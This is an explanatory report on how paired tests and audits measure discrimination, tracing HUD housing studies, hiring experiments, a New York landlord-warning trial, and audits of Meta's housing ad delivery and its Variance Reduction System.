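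Subtracting is meant to remove differences in treatment that have nothing to do with race, such as when an agent is in a hurry to get home when the second tester arrives. To find out how much of the difference was chance, the researchers in 2000 sent three testers, two of them of the same race, to some agents in two metropolitan areas. Turner and James report that most, and perhaps all, of the cases in which agents favoured minority testers looked random. If some agents systematically favour minority applicants, the net measure will understate how often other agents discriminate against them.

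The gross and net measures can show different trends. Between 1989 and 2000, the share of tests in which white buyers inspected more homes than Black buyers (the gross measure) rose from 24 to 43 percent. The share in which Black buyers inspected more homes rose from 12 to 31 percent, so the difference between the two shares (the net measure) stayed at 12 points.

The gross measure can also exaggerate progress. Between 1977 and 2012, it fell by 25 points for Black renters asking whether an advertised home was available, while the net measure fell by 19. The other 6 points probably reflect a decline in random differences. For reasons like this, the 2012 study gave more weight to net measures than the earlier studies had.

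### What changed between 1977 and 2012

The table shows net measures from Oh and Yinger's comparison, in percentage points. A positive number means that agents favoured white testers.

| | 1977 | 1989 | 2000 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black renters: told the advertised home was unavailable | 19 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Black renters: inspected fewer homes | 6 | 19 | 7 | 3 |
| Black buyers: told the advertised home was unavailable | 10 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
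| Black buyers: inspected fewer homes | 10 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Black buyers: heard about homes in less white areas | – | −6 | 4 | 8 |
| Hispanic renters: inspected fewer homes | – | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Hispanic buyers: inspected fewer homes | – | 13 | −2 | 1 |

By 2012, agents were no more likely to tell a Black tester than a white tester that an advertised home was unavailable. They told only the white tester that it was available in 5 percent of rental tests and 13 percent of sales tests, but they told only the Black tester about as often. The difference between those two rates had fallen greatly, and it kept falling through three changes in the study's design, so the fall is hard to attribute to any one of them. But agents still showed Black buyers fewer homes than white buyers, and that gap had barely changed in 35 years.

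The figures for Black renters between 1977 and 1989 look like displacement, in which discrimination reappears at another step. Fewer agents refused them outright, but more showed them fewer homes. Turner, Santos and colleagues (2013), in *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, suggest that the first change may have caused the second, because applicants whom agents would once have refused were now getting far enough to receive worse service. Another possible explanation is that testers in 1977 asked only for a type of home, which may have affected what agents showed them. The 1989 study concluded that discrimination against Black home seekers had not changed significantly overall but had become subtler.

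Steering, which means guiding people towards different neighbourhoods according to their race, became more common in the tests, but the effect was small. In 2012, the neighbourhoods agents recommended to white buyers were on average less than 2 percentage points whiter than those they recommended to Black and Asian buyers. Most of the advertised homes were in mainly white areas, so the studies provide little evidence about steering elsewhere.

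Turner and colleagues warn that the four studies do not allow precise comparisons. They compared 2000 with 2012 on four measures for renters and six for buyers, and most of the confidence intervals were too wide to establish a change in either direction. Four changes were statistically significant, including a fall in the share of Black renters whom agents told that an advertised home was no longer available. If the researchers made all ten comparisons for each group of Black, Hispanic and Asian testers, they made 30 in total. At the 10 percent level that the study used for its other findings, about three would be significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

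This imprecision was partly deliberate. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) prioritized describing current practice over measuring change. By 2012 people were looking for homes online, and repeating the old newspaper method would have measured a disappearing part of the market. HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) adds that the foreclosure crisis had altered the market since the previous study. Running both methods for one round would have required many extra tests.

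Differences between testers also make the trend uncertain. In the 2012 study, coders judged each tester's race or ethnicity from the tester's name, a recording of their voice and a photograph. Minority testers whom the coders could easily identify faced more discrimination than those who might pass for white. A study whose testers were easier to identify would therefore find more discrimination in the same market. No earlier national study had assessed how identifiable its testers were, so researchers can't correct the trend for this difference.

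All four studies also share some limitations. They use well-qualified testers, stop before a formal application, and leave out landlords who never advertise. Pitingolo and Ross (2015), in *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012*, note that the large declines found in 2000 set off a debate about whether paired tests understate discrimination. An underestimate that stayed the same size would cancel out in a comparison of two rounds. But if the landlords most inclined to discriminate gradually switched to finding tenants privately, the measured disparity would fall even if no landlord discriminated less.

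Turner and colleagues take the long decline in outright refusals as a sign that enforcement and public education are working. That is plausible, but the studies were not designed to test it. Federal law covered the entire country, so there was no comparison group, and surveys over the same decades found that racial prejudice was declining. The drop in refusals could be due to the law, changing attitudes or both.

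### Are the testers really alike?

In the 1990s the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that paired tests could give the wrong answer even when researchers ran them carefully. One reason they gave was that researchers can match two testers on age, dress and income, but an employer or landlord may respond to a difference that nobody thought to match. The testers may also influence the result. In well-known hiring tests by the Urban Institute, a research organisation, the testers' training covered "the pervasive problem of discrimination", which could have led some of them to behave in ways that produced the expected outcome.

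The housing researchers told testers the purpose of the tests partly to prepare them for how agents might treat them. In 1989, a Black tester got out of a car and saw the agent react visibly, jump into another car and drive away. Many testers came back upset, and the 2000 study trained its testers for such treatment so that they would not overreact and spoil the test. Testers who train together can also see the racial mix of the group, and might guess the purpose if they weren't told.

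Written applications avoid most of these problems. In a correspondence study, researchers send invented applications and signal race or ethnicity through the name, which they can assign at random. But a name may also suggest social class, and the method covers less of the process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in employment, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview.

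Heckman and Siegelman's other objection applies even to perfectly matched written applications. Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, sets it out as a model of an employer who interviews applicants if their expected quality clears a bar. Some of that quality is visible on the CV and some is not. If the unseen part has the same average in both groups and follows a normal distribution, the chance of an interview is

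P(interview) = Φ((x − c)/σ),

where x is the quality shown on the CV, c is the bar, σ is the spread of unseen quality within the applicant's group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the employer has no prejudice, but σ is 1 for white applicants and 0.8 for Black applicants.

| Position of the bar | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
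| 1 unit above the CV | 15.9% | 10.6% | 5.3 |
| Level with the CV | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1 unit below the CV | 84.1% | 89.4% | −5.3 |

Unusually good and unusually bad unseen qualities are both more common in the group whose unseen qualities vary more. This gives that group an advantage when CVs are weak, because an applicant then needs unusually good unseen qualities to meet the employer's standard. It puts the group at a disadvantage when CVs are strong, because only unusually bad unseen qualities would then rule an applicant out. The direction of the bias in a real study is uncertain because nobody knows for sure which group varies more.

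This problem especially affects repeated audits. If employers lower their standards during a labour shortage, or the auditor writes slightly better CVs for the re-audit, the gap in this example can disappear without any change in employers' attitudes. A re-audit should therefore use CVs of the same quality and report the overall callback rate, since a large change in that rate suggests that employers' standards have changed.

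An auditor testing for equal treatment could reasonably count the gap as discrimination, whatever the employer's motive, because the employer treats two identical CVs differently based on each applicant's group. It doesn't count as discrimination in the model, because the employer doesn't mark anyone down for their race. The objection is stronger against using the gap to measure prejudice or to predict what would happen with different CVs.

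Neumark's solution is to send CVs of varying quality. In the formula, improving the CV has less effect on the chance of an interview when σ is large. By comparing how strongly the two groups' callbacks respond to better CVs, a researcher can estimate the ratio of the spreads and remove the bias. The method assumes that employers value the same qualification equally in both groups, which may not be true.

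In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich applied the correction to the ten existing studies that had suitable data. The four housing studies still showed discrimination. Just over half of the estimates from the six labour market studies fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. An estimate that loses significance may have become less precise rather than much smaller, so this result weakens the evidence of hiring discrimination but does not show that there was none.

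Audits measure discrimination at the average firm, but Heckman (1998) argues in *Detecting Discrimination* that the level of discrimination in a market depends on the marginal firm. If half of employers rejected all Black applicants but Black workers could find equally good jobs with the other half, an audit would find severe discrimination even though the workers' wages might hardly suffer. The workers would still have to send more applications, which an auditor may well consider a harm in itself.

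### Has hiring discrimination declined?

For the best-known correspondence study of hiring in the United States, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent CVs to employers in 2001 and 2002. Some CVs had white-sounding names, such as Emily and Greg, and others had Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. In Neumark and Rich's re-analysis, CVs with white-sounding names had a callback rate of 9.7 percent, about 3 percentage points higher than those with Black-sounding names.

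Hiring has no equivalent of the four national housing studies, so evidence about trends comes mainly from pooling separate experiments. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a 2017 meta-analysis by Lincoln Quillian and colleagues that found no change in discrimination against Black applicants between 1989 and 2015. The analysis found some sign of a decline for Latino applicants, but the data were sparse.

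These results contrast sharply with those for housing, although the two sets of studies measure different things. A callback is a decision about whether to pursue an applicant at all, and in housing, early refusals of this kind declined most. One possible explanation is that an employer can ignore most applications without giving a reason, whereas an agent who says an advertised home is taken makes a claim that a second caller can check.

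A flat trend across separate experiments is also weaker evidence than a flat trend in one repeated study, because the experiments covered different cities, occupations and stages of the economic cycle. Journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. If discrimination had declined and more studies had found no effect, some of those results might have gone unpublished, which would keep the published average too high. Because the experiments tested different employers, the trend cannot show whether particular firms improved while others got worse.

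### A randomised trial of warnings to landlords

The housing studies and hiring experiments cannot separate a policy's effect from the effects of other changes. In *Can the Government Deter Discrimination?*, Fang, Guess and Humphreys (2019) report a trial that could do so. They worked with New York City to test whether a phone call from the city would make landlords discriminate less, and measured the result with matched testers.

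The trial ran from April 2012 to December 2013. Each day the researchers sampled rental advertisements from Craigslist, and three testers of the same gender, one white, one Black and one Hispanic, phoned about each home. The testers had matching invented incomes, occupations and households. They pursued 2,711 advertisements. In 653 cases, all three testers got an appointment, and the researchers included the landlord in the experiment. Nearly 85 percent of the people counted as landlords were brokers.

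The city then randomly assigned each landlord to one of three conditions:

- no call;
- a monitoring call, in which a city employee said that the Commission on Human Rights was reminding landlords and brokers of their duties under fair housing law;
- a punitive call, which added that discrimination is illegal and could lead to damages and civil penalties of up to $250,000.

The calls came about two hours before the first appointment. The testers, who did not know which landlords had received a call, then viewed the home and recorded whether the landlord called them back or offered them the home.

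Fang and colleagues based the messages on a simple model in which a landlord discriminates if b > p × c, where b is the benefit the landlord sees in discriminating, p is the perceived chance of punishment and c is its severity. The monitoring call should raise p, and the punitive call should raise both p and c. Either call might also lower b by reminding the landlord of a social norm. The trial cannot separate these effects, and other research suggests that threats sometimes backfire by weakening people's own willingness to do the right thing.

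Among landlords who received no call, 21.3 percent called the white tester back and 14.9 percent called the Hispanic tester back, a gap of 6.4 points. The gap in offers was 4.9 points. Black testers had smaller disadvantages of 4.6 points in callbacks and 2.0 points in offers, neither statistically significant.

The next table shows how each call changed the gap with white testers, in percentage points. A negative number means less discrimination.

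| | Black testers | Hispanic testers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring call: callbacks | −0.6 (p = 0.90) | −3.7 (p = 0.41) |
| Monitoring call: offers | −0.4 (p = 0.90) | −1.9 (p = 0.59) |
| Punitive call: callbacks | +2.0 (p = 0.68) | −6.6 (p = 0.056) |
| Punitive call: offers | +1.8 (p = 0.62) | −2.3 (p = 0.52) |

The most promising of the eight results is the effect of the punitive call on callbacks to Hispanic testers, which narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. When Fang and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons, they could not rule out that the calls had no effect. The estimated effect is also slightly larger than the gap the call was meant to close, which suggests that luck contributed to the estimate.

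The trial was large for one that uses live testers, but still too small to detect the call's effect reliably. Among landlords who received no call, the callback gap for Hispanic testers had a standard error of about 2.6 points. Comparing two groups of that size raises the standard error to about 3.7 points, so the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting only effects of at least 10 points. Even if the call had completely ended discrimination against Hispanic applicants, the result would more likely than not have been statistically insignificant. Detecting such an effect reliably would have required about 1,700 landlords instead of 653, which at the same success rate would have meant pursuing about 7,000 advertisements.

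A city deciding whether to make such calls may care more about the probability that they work than about statistical significance. Fang and colleagues estimated a probability of about 94 percent that the punitive call reduced discrimination against Hispanic testers in callbacks, but a probability of roughly two thirds that it increased discrimination against Black testers. Although the second figure is only weak evidence of harm, it is a good reason to try the call on more landlords before adopting it citywide, and to report the results for each group separately.

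The researchers compared the landlords who were called with those who received no call, so they did not need a baseline audit of each landlord. This is useful when testers are people, because a landlord could easily become suspicious if a second trio asked similar questions.

The trial also shows why its designers measured landlords' behaviour instead of asking applicants how they felt. Testers' own ratings of their treatment showed no discrimination against Hispanic testers, and Black testers, if anything, reported better treatment than white testers did. The ratings are not very reliable, since they were missing in 25 to 30 percent of cases, but they probably showed no discrimination because someone who never gets a call back can't know that another applicant did. A city that relied on complaints or satisfaction surveys could have concluded that there was nothing to correct.

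An audit's result depends heavily on whom it samples. HUD's 2012 study covered the New York area at about the same time as the trial and found that agents followed up with Hispanic testers slightly more often than with white testers (6.9 percent versus 5.4 percent). That study included northern New Jersey and used more sources than Craigslist. Its New York sample was only a little over half the size of the trial's no-call group, so the difference may be mostly noise. If one study had been the baseline and the other the re-audit, the city might have reported a large change that hadn't happened.

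The trial does not show how long any effect would last. Testers began their visits about two hours after the calls, so even a clear reduction in discrimination would have been weak evidence of how the same landlords would treat applicants a month later.

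## Facebook housing advertisements, 2016 to 2026

Facebook's software decides who sees a housing advertisement, whereas paired tests of landlords begin with an advertisement that both testers have seen. Journalists, academics and a reviewer paid by the company have audited Facebook's housing ads in several rounds since 2016, and the company has changed its advertising system several times in response.

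Two steps determine who sees an ad. In targeting, the advertiser picks an audience, such as adults in New York who are looking for a home. In delivery, Facebook's software chooses which members of that audience see it. Either step can produce a disparity, but the first audits covered only targeting.

### ProPublica's test and its repeat

In October 2016 the news organisation ProPublica bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories, aimed at house hunters. It used Facebook's menu to exclude anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook inferred these affinities from the pages and posts that users had liked, and maintained that they were not the same as race. Facebook approved the ad 15 minutes after ProPublica ordered it.

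In November 2016, Facebook promised to stop advertisers from filtering by ethnicity in ads for housing, employment or credit (*Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy*, 2016). In February 2017, it announced an automated system to detect such ads. Advertisers in these three categories who selected audiences in other ways would have to certify that they were complying with anti-discrimination law.

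ProPublica repeated its test in November 2017 with the same targeting, and Facebook approved the ad within minutes. The reporters bought dozens of rental ads in total, excluding groups such as Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every one and never asked for a certificate. Only one ad, which excluded people interested in Islam, took longer than three minutes to approve. Facebook blamed a technical failure and said that its system had flagged millions of ads.

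The repeat was a good re-audit, with one difference from the baseline. The 2016 ad did not offer a home, while the 2017 ad offered an invented apartment. The 2017 ad therefore broke Facebook's rules more clearly, and a working filter should have been more likely to catch it. Facebook's figure of millions does not rebut the result, because it counts only the ads the system caught. A filter that caught even 12 percent of such ads, each independently of the others, would have had about a 95 percent chance of stopping at least one in a batch of 24.

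Facebook also approved an ad that ProPublica targeted at Brooklyn ZIP codes where more than half of the residents were non-Hispanic white. Advertisers could therefore have got round a ban on ethnic categories by targeting neighbourhoods.

### A settlement about targeting and a study of delivery

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued Facebook in 2018, alleging that advertisers could still exclude protected groups, including mothers and disabled people (ProPublica, 2018). The two sides settled in March 2019. According to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report on a later settlement, the 2019 settlement required Facebook to limit the targeting options for housing ads, check which ads were for housing, and let the public search the active ones.

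These duties mainly restricted what advertisers could do. In the same year, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues published a study of ad delivery. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first study to use paired ads to separate the platform's choices from the advertiser's. The auditor runs two ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and changes only the content. Suppose that 70 percent of the people who see one job ad are men, compared with 45 percent for the other. Because the budget and target audience were the same, the difference must come from how the platform matched each ad to its users.

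Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues found that ad delivery was skewed by gender and race. Discrimination may have moved from targeting to delivery after the correction, or the skew may have existed all along. Without a comparable measurement from before the restrictions, nobody can tell whether they increased or reduced the skew.

Facebook also replaced a targeting tool called Lookalike Audience with a new version for housing advertisers, Special Ad Audience. With Lookalike Audience, an advertiser supplied a list of people, such as its existing customers, and the tool found other users who resembled them. If a letting agency's customers were mostly white, the users it found would tend to be white too. Imana and colleagues report that Sapiezynski and colleagues audited both tools and found that demographic bias persisted despite the settlement. Checking only whether Facebook had withdrawn the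 old tool would have missed this bias.

### The 2022 settlement

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and announced a settlement the same day. The suit was the department's first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint covered the targeting options, Special Ad Audience, and the delivery algorithms. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to build a system to reduce disparities in delivery. If the department found the new system inadequate, the case would go to court.

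The result was the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which Meta launched in early 2023. While an ad runs, VRS compares the people who see it with the audience the advertiser chose. If the two differ, VRS changes the bids for showing the ad to particular users.

The comparison uses impressions. An impression is one display of an ad to one user, so showing an ad to the same person five times makes five impressions. Imana and colleagues set out two ratios for each group:

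- The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that the target audience received over the previous 30 days.
- The delivery ratio is the group's share of this particular ad's impressions.

Meta then calculates

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|,

where the sum runs over all groups. This is not the variance that statisticians use. It is roughly the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two distributions to match. Meta calculates it separately for sex, with two groups, and for race, with four.

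The next table applies the formula to two invented ads with the same target audience.

| | White | Hispanic | African American | Other | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 56% | 19% | 13% | 12% | |
| Delivery ratio, ad 1 | 50% | 17% | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| Delivery ratio, ad 2 | 62% | 21% | 3% | 14% | 10% |

For both ads, the four differences are 6, 2, 10 and 2 points, and half their sum is 10. The two ads get the same score because the formula doesn't account for the direction of a difference. But African Americans receive less than a quarter of the ad 2 impressions that their eligible ratio implies. Ad 2 would still satisfy the looser of the settlement's two thresholds, a variance of 10 percent.

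The eligible ratio also gives more weight to people who see more ads. If an audience consists of 100 men who each saw 600 ads in the past month and 100 women who each saw 400, the target is 60 percent male. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that a platform should define its fairness goal independently of past delivery. Otherwise, if Facebook has been showing fewer ads to one group, the target will partly reproduce that disparity.

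Meta calculates variance by sex and by race separately, so it can miss discrimination against combinations of the two. For example, a target audience could be half men and half women, and half Black and half white. If Meta showed an ad only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, the variance would be zero on both measures even though no Black women saw the ad. VRS also doesn't cover religion, disability, family status or national origin, all of which were in the complaint.

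### How VRS changes an ad's audience

Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an ad, it runs an auction among the ads that target that user. The ad with the highest total value wins, where

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Meta usually sets the bids, within the advertiser's budget. If Meta's models predict that women are less likely to click on an ad, the ad will lose more auctions to reach women, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

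VRS multiplies the bid. Suppose an ad has a bid of 5, an estimated action rate of 0.02 for a particular woman and a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 5 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.15, so it loses to a rival at 0.18. If too few women have seen the ad, VRS might double the bid, which raises the total value to 0.25, and the ad wins. For users from a group that has already seen too much of the ad, VRS can reduce the bid.

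The part of VRS that makes these adjustments uses a machine learning model to predict which adjustment will reduce the ad's variance. It works from a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of that variance, and does not receive any individual's gender or race. To measure variance, Meta takes gender from users' profiles, estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, and adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy. Advertisers do not see the adjustments or their effect on the cost.

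### Coverage targets and four-monthly reports

In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold. The targets rose in stages. For example, among ads with at least 300 impressions, 69.7 percent had to have a racial variance of 10 percent or less by the end of April 2023, and 80.1 percent by the end of December.

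Meta reported its coverage every four months to Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed its compliance. The table combines the final targets with the results from Guidehouse's March 2024 report and the two it issued later that year.

| | Target | Sep–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At least 300 impressions** | | | | |
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
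| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| **More than 1,000 impressions** | | | | |
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
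| Race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in all three periods. Its *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) had already presented the reviewer's first verification as an important step towards fairness in its ads system.

These figures show how many ads were within the limits, but not how many were within them because of VRS. Measuring that would require a baseline from before the launch or a comparison group of ads without VRS. This matters most for sex, because many ads may have met the threshold without VRS. When Imana and colleagues later ran ads without VRS, 15 of the 18 on which they measured gender had a variance below 5 percent.

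The rounds also used slightly different methods. In 2023 Meta counted only ads that started and finished within the four months, but from 2024 it counted every ad that finished in the period. In early 2024 it left out some ads that advertisers had labelled as both housing and another category, such as employment. Coverage for race rose most between the two periods of 2024, after the counting rule changed, so the change in the rule is unlikely to explain the rise.

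### What the paid reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid for its work, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. For each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Meta sent Guidehouse the number of impressions by group, both for the target audience and for the ad itself. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage. In all three reports, its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly, as expected, because both used the same counts and formula.

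Guidehouse also ran a more demanding test of the calculations. For its October 2024 report, it created 10 million artificial users and 10,000 artificial ads, and compared its own results with those from Meta's software. While investigating the results of an earlier round of this test, Meta discovered that the tool that sampled target audiences often returned too few people. Between 24 November and 31 December 2023, only 73.2 percent of samples contained the full number of people requested. Meta introduced a new tool in January 2024.

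Guidehouse treated samples of at least 385 people as large enough because they give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, but that margin is as large as the stricter variance threshold. Meta's intended sample of 6,000 would have a margin of about 1.3 points. In practice, over 99.7 percent of the samples had at least 385 people. Sampling error also tends to inflate measured disparities, which lowers Meta's measured coverage at the stricter threshold. In the artificial data, Meta's samples put coverage for race at that threshold at 52.9 percent, slightly below the true 53.5 percent.

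The method of estimating race matters more. Meta assigns a user to a racial group if the estimated probability is at least 50 percent. When Guidehouse raised this cut-off to 60 percent in the artificial data and left out Meta's privacy noise, coverage fell from 54.1 to 52.2 percent at the 5 percent threshold and rose from 78.6 to 80.5 percent at the 10 percent threshold. These shifts are similar in size to the margins of 1 to 2 points by which Meta met its targets for race in late 2023. Guidehouse accepted the 50 percent cut-off because it is standard practice.

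Guidehouse could not see data on individual users and did not run test ads, so it had little way to check whether the impression counts were right. Imana and colleagues add that Meta did not tell Guidehouse how much noise it added for privacy, although Guidehouse's report refers to an agreement that defines those settings. More importantly, Guidehouse was not told what the ads cost or how many different people saw each one. The settlement required Meta to supply whatever was necessary to verify the agreed measures, but these did not include cost or the number of people reached.

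### Running the same ad with and without VRS

Imana and colleagues carried out the first fully independent test of VRS. They ran each ad twice, once with a label declaring it a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and once without. The ads were not really for housing, because Facebook requires advertisers to declare real housing ads. They promoted six things:

- a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women
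- golf, stereotypically associated with white men
- two universities
- insurance
- a financial product.

The researchers used six ads, two characteristics (race and gender) and three audiences for each combination, which gave them 36 pairs. Each audience came from North Carolina's voter records and contained 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Every ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average. Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers drew Black voters from some media markets and white voters from others, which let them infer race from location.

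VRS reduced racial variance from above 10 percent to below 10 percent in all 18 pairs, and to below 5 percent in 15 of them. Random variation is a poor explanation for these results, since the chance error in one group's share of 1,500 impressions is only about 1.3 points. Gender variance was smaller to begin with, and VRS reduced it in only some cases.

The two copies of each ad ran on separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. They may therefore have faced different competition from other advertisers, but this is unlikely to push all 18 pairs in the same direction. A housing label could also trigger changes besides VRS, and those could push all the pairs in the same direction.

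#### The estimated target

The researchers did not know Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with VRS. This gave targets of 42 percent Black and 58 percent white, and 45 percent male and 55 percent female. The method is partly circular, because ads with VRS will tend to be close to their own average even if that average is far from Meta's real target.

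Imana and colleagues checked the estimate against a different source, Facebook's audience tool. They had uploaded equal numbers from each group, but Facebook could not match everyone to an account. The matched audiences appeared to be 43 percent Black and 45 percent male, very close to the estimated targets. This supports the estimate, but the tool gives only a range for each group's size, and it counts people, while Meta's target counts impressions.

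The hair product ad's audience was 60 to 65 percent Black without VRS and 43 to 44 percent Black with it, so VRS brought the ad closer to any target below about 51 percent. The true target would be higher than that only if Black users in the matched audience had seen nearly 40 percent more ads per person than white users. The claim that VRS reduced racial variance is therefore fairly secure for this ad. The number of ads with variance below 5 or 10 percent is less certain, because an error of a few points in the target could change it.

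#### Employment and credit ads

Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads, without committing to the same targets. Imana and colleagues tested this by labeling the hair product ad as an employment or credit ad. The audiences were then 55 to 60 percent Black, much closer to the 60 to 65 percent without a label than to the 43 to 44 percent with a housing label. Variance stayed above 10 percent.

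This suggests that VRS was much weaker where no court was supervising it. But the researchers tested only one ad, which had an unusually strong skew, on three audiences. Real job and loan ads could produce a different result.

#### Reach and cost

Reach is the number of different people who see an ad. Across the 36 pairs, mean reach was 9.82 percent lower with VRS, and the mean cost per person reached was 12.02 percent higher. These are nearly the same finding, because with a fixed budget, a 9.8 percent fall in reach raises the cost per person by about 10.9 percent.

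The likely reason is that Facebook normally spends an advertiser's budget on the users it expects to respond at the lowest cost. VRS makes it bid for other users, who cost more to reach, so the same $20 buys less.

The extra cost may be lower for typical housing ads, because the researchers chose ads that were likely to have skewed audiences. If an ad's audience already matches the target, there is little need for VRS to change the bids. But even a small extra cost per person could add up to a substantial amount across all housing ads, and advertisers cannot see it on their bills.

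### How Meta could comply without helping anyone

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could satisfy the settlement without improving access to housing ads. They identify three gaps.

The variance measure counts impressions instead of people. If the target is half men and half women, and Facebook shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman, the variance is zero. This example is extreme, and the researchers do not show that VRS repeats ads this much, but Guidehouse could not have detected such repetition because the data it received contained only impressions. The researchers recommend measuring variance by reach, the number of different people shown the ad.

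**Exempting the largest ads.** Coverage counts an ad with 1,000 impressions the same as one with a million. Meta could therefore meet the 81 percent target for race while leaving the largest 19 percent of ads uncorrected. To gauge the possible effect, the researchers examined about 32,900 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19 percent accounted for 78.9 percent of those impressions. The stricter variance threshold allows Meta to leave out 39 percent of ads, and the largest 39 percent accounted for 90.3 percent of impressions.

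There is no evidence that Meta deliberately exempted larger ads from VRS. The Justice Department said that VRS would operate on all housing ads, and coverage was higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than among all ads with at least 300. This is some evidence against an exemption, but an ad with 2,000 impressions is still small. Imana and colleagues recommend a separate coverage target for each size of ad, which would show whether larger ads are exempt.

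Meta could also meet its targets by levelling down, which means showing an ad less often to the better-served group. The next table shows three ways to bring the variance to zero for an invented ad with a target of half men and half women.

| | Impressions to men | Impressions to women | Total | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Levelling up | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 0% |
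| Moving impressions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Levelling down | 400 | 400 | 800 | 0% |

A compliance report based on variance would give all three corrections the same score. With levelling down, women see the ad no more often than before and men see it less. With levelling up, women see it more often and men see it as often as before, but somebody has to pay for another 200 impressions. If the advertiser's budget is fixed, Meta would have to charge less per impression.

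The researchers looked for levelling down in the six pairs that used the hair product ad. Both groups lost reach in four pairs, three of which compared men and women. In a fifth, one group lost heavily and the other did not make a corresponding gain. Of the three comparisons by race, where VRS had the most to correct, only one showed both groups losing reach. This is good evidence that levelling down can happen, but too little to show how often it happens with housing ads.

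Levelling down can arguably still be useful. If only one household can rent an apartment, a woman may benefit when fewer men see the ad, even if she is no more likely to see it herself. The Fair Housing Act also prohibits discrimination but doesn't require an ad to reach a minimum number of people. These arguments are weaker when a landlord has many vacancies or a lender can serve every qualified applicant. Reduced reach also directly harms people in the disadvantaged group who would have seen the ad without the correction.

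The researchers suggest barring VRS from reducing an ad's total impressions, or having Meta share the cost with advertisers. They cite simulations by Joachim Baumann and colleagues in which fairness measures for ads risked levelling down unless the platform had such a constraint. The reviewer could easily audit either change if it received each ad's reach and spending along with its variance.

### Splitting the budget

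Fairer delivery may be possible without the higher cost. Imana and colleagues compared VRS with a simpler method, in which they split the $20 into separate $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They made another 36 comparisons with the same six ads.

In the vast majority of cases, splitting the budget between groups reached more Black, white, female and male users than Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) did. It also cost less per person reached. Advertisers can easily understand this method, since they only decide how much to spend on each group.

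The method has limitations, several of which the researchers acknowledge. Equal spending does not guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. The number of campaigns also multiplies with each added characteristic. Four racial groups and two sexes require eight campaigns, and adding five age bands would bring the total to 40. Results from $5 campaigns may not hold for an advertiser who spends thousands.

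Housing advertisers could not simply split their budgets by race themselves. They often do not know the race of the people in their audience, and the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting options that directly relate to race or sex. Imana and colleagues propose that Meta split the budgets for them, using the race estimates it already makes for its Variance Reduction System (VRS). This seems technically feasible, since Meta already has tools that divide budgets automatically, but allocating money explicitly by estimated race might raise new legal objections.

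### After court oversight

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. In December 2025, the Justice Department's public page about the case still listed only five Guidehouse reports, the last of which covered May to August 2024. Nobody had updated the page since January 2025, and the department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025) is dated the same month.

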